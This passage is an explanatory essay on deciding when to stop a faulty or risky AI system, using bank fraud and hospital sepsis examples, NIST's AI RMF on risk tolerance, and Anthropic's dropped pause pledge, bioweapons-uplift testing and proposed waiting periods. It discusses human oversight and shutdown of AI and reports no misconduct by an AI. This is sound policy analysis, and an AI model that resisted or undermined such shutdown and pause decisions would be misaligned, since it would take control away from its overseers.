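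A clean record is weak evidence here, as is a short run of passed tests. After 300 days without a $20 million loss, the bank cannot confidently exclude a daily chance of 1%, three times the switching point. It would need about 880 days without one to show that *q* is below 0.34%. Even that record would be of limited use after a fault, because the model or its surroundings have changed.

*Severe events* may have no agreed probability or price. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in its tests of whether its models could help people make biological weapons. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that it was high. The results of a longer laboratory trial were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. NIST's *Framing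 Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, warns that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that it is high or low.

In such cases the bank can work backwards. Even if it cannot estimate *q*, it can ask its fraud experts whether one $20 million loss in 300 days seems plausible. If the loss could be $100 million, it can ask whether one in about 1,500 days seems plausible. If the experts cannot rule out a loss at that rate, the bank has a reason to remove the dangerous permission or switch the model off.

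Because the formula uses averages, it also ignores whether the bank could survive a large loss. It treats a 0.34% daily chance of losing $20 million the same as paying $68,000 every day. A large bank might accept either, but a small bank that would fail after a $20 million loss should switch the model off well before *q* reaches 0.34%.

*Harm to outsiders* is missing from the bank's cost estimate unless someone adds it. A refused payment may cost the bank $2 in lost fees and leave a customer without medicine. If customers bear the losses from some kinds of fraud, the bank could even lower its estimate by protecting them less. NIST asks organisations to examine non-monetary costs in Map 3.2 of the AI RMF, and notes that the people harmed are not always direct users of the system.

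NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It announces draft guidance on expressing technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can compare them with other risks. This would help a bank weigh a faulty model against other problems, such as a shortage of staff. But harm to customers damages the bank's reputation only if people find out about it, and some harm never becomes public. The bank could instead set a limit that applies regardless of savings, such as a maximum number of customers it can wrongly lock out of their money each day.

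### Precaution when the model protects people

When the numbers are in doubt, one attractive and simpler rule is to stop any system that might cause severe harm until someone has shown that it is safe. Wasil and colleagues defend a version of this rule for the most capable AI systems. They want developers to present evidence that the systems' risks are below limits set by a regulator, not just a lack of evidence of danger.

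The rule works well before release, because nobody depends on the system yet and waiting does little harm beyond delaying the benefits. The rule is harder to apply to a running service that protects people, because stopping the service can also cause severe harm.

Suppose a hospital's sepsis alert normally saves ten patients a month whom staff would otherwise have treated too late, and a fault now makes it miss three of them. If the hospital switches the alert off, it loses the other seven as well. Switching it off would be right only if the faulty alert did more harm than that in some other way, for example by producing so many false alarms that nurses neglected other patients. The University of Michigan's hospital deactivated its sepsis alert in 2020 because of false alarms.

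A rule that forbids every action that could cause severe harm would forbid both running the alert and stopping it, so the hospital has to compare the two. NIST similarly warns that trying to eliminate negative risk entirely can be counterproductive, since organisations cannot prevent every failure and may waste scarce resources trying. It also calls for a baseline of human performance when AI replaces or assists people, though it admits that such baselines are hard to establish.

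This is thin evidence of how much harm precaution can do, because NIST gives no figures and the sepsis numbers above are invented. Still, there seems to be more reason to stop a system when the harm from running it is irreversible and the harm from waiting is not. If the bank's refund agent starts sending money to the wrong people, the bank can stop it, because customers with genuine claims can wait three days for a person to handle them. When both harms are irreversible, as with the sepsis alert, a narrower measure is usually better than a complete stop. The hospital might keep the alert on the wards where it still works and add nurses elsewhere.

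### How much risk is acceptable?

*Risk tolerance is* how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. The AI RMF tells organisations to determine and document their tolerance but does not prescribe a level. NIST would expect the bank to decide for itself whether a 0.1% daily chance of a $20 million loss is acceptable.

Wasil and colleagues count this among the framework's main limitations, along with its voluntary status. Other dangerous industries have numerical limits. US reactor designers, for example, must show that they expect damage to a reactor's core less than once in 10,000 years. Wasil and colleagues offer some illustrative limits for advanced AI, such as a 1 in 100,000 chance that AI-enabled biological weapons lead to a major global security risk. They do not explain how to measure so small a probability, and Anthropic's experience with biological tests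 suggests it would be very difficult.

In a comment on the 2022 second draft of NIST's framework, the civil liberties group ACLU asked for more substantial guidance on whether to build or deploy an AI system at all, including how to consider non-AI alternatives. It also wanted NIST to address the incentives of profit-seeking organisations. The final version mentions "viable non-AI alternative systems" under Manage 2.1, but leaves each organisation to decide how seriously to take them.

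According to NIST, risk tolerance depends on how the system is used. An error rate that nobody would notice in film recommendations could be intolerable in a sepsis alert. Tolerance also varies with the law, the industry and the organisation's resources, and it changes over time. NIST therefore expects organisations to follow their sector's existing limits and to define a reasonable tolerance where there are none. It concedes that its framework may not yet be easy to apply where people cannot settle on a tolerance.

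This is a good argument against setting a single limit for all AI systems, but a weaker one against setting limits at all, because the nuclear limits are also specific to one use. A regulator could set one limit for sepsis alerts and another for fraud models. The argument is weakest where an organisation takes the profit and other people bear the risk, because the organisation will tend to set a high limit on how much risk those people should tolerate.

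The AI RMF's one firm instruction is that when a risk is unacceptable, work on the system and its use "should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation has the risk under control. NIST gives three examples of unacceptable risk: significant negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are occurring, or catastrophic risks are present. Wasil and colleagues strongly agree with the instruction but would like a regulator to judge when it applies.

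The words "in a safe manner" matter as much as the word "cease". A bank that turned off its fraud model without a fallback would have to refuse or accept every payment, and neither is safe. *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, by the US privacy group EPIC, summarizes one set of NIST's suggested actions as advice to decommission systems that exceed risk tolerance. A bank can follow that advice only if it has set a tolerance. It might write, for example, that it will switch off any model if its fraud experts think a loss above $20 million is likely to happen more than once every three years, or if more than 500 honest customers a day lose access to their accounts.

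### Commercial pressure and Anthropic's pause pledge

A risk tolerance written in advance helps only if the organisation keeps to it when stopping becomes expensive. Anthropic's pledge to pause is the best-known test of this among AI companies, and the company dropped the pledge before having to act on it.

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks that set thresholds for dangerous abilities and the safeguards required at each one. The company originally committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

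The pledge always had an exception. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second version also allowed this if a competitor had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Many people still understood the pledge as binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

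Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the pledge. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic gives a collective action problem as the main reason. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

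Under the new policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, meaning those able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams. The first is when Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, though the promise lapses if it stops believing that it has a significant lead. The second is when all the competitors with such models can show strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. In April the company added a clarification, which Anthropic (2026) describes as minor, that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

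Williams and Freund present both sides fairly. Without the pledge, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable, and a pause would have been a credible warning that could have pushed governments to act. Other companies may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. In the change's favor, the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The new policy also requires regular public reports on risk, including the risk from some models used only inside the company. Williams and Freund conclude that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments a company won't follow, but they note that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

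They also thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused. Its training pauses since then, including the delay it announced on 30 November, show that a company can pause without a pledge. But these pauses were short, and Anthropic chose their timing. A pledge matters most when a pause would be long and a competitor would overtake the company, and no company has publicly been in that situation.

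The November delay, which came eleven days after Anthropic's stock market debut, also shows how difficult it is to measure commercial pressure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays" to launches. Yet *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose by about 7% when the market opened. Investors may have thought that a short delay would protect the company's reputation. But the rise is weak evidence of that, because they may also have been reacting to rumours that weekend of a breakthrough in defeating encryption, which Anthropic had not confirmed.

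In the same announcement, Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Nolan reports that Anthropic will try a waiting period on its own, but one of only 14 days. The difference roughly indicates how much less caution a company will accept alone than it would if its competitors had to do the same. This supports both Anthropic's argument about collective action and the critics who say that voluntary promises will always fall short.

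Amodei accepts that competition can lower safety standards, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he argues that a careful company at the front can raise them by example. He wants the industry to slow down, but argues that a complete pause would be neither feasible nor desirable. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company racing to stay in front encourages others to race too, and considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Anthropic planned to publish a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

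A bank has less excuse for giving in to pressure to keep a faulty model running. Switching off its fraud model for ten days doesn't make other banks' customers less safe, so the argument about careless competitors doesn't apply. The bank will still feel the pressure, which will mostly affect its estimates. In the example, the bank would switch the model off if *q* were 0.4% but patch it and keep it running if *q* were 0.3%, and nobody could prove either figure wrong. The estimate should therefore come from someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the model running, and the bank should record it, with the reasons, before anyone works out which option it supports.
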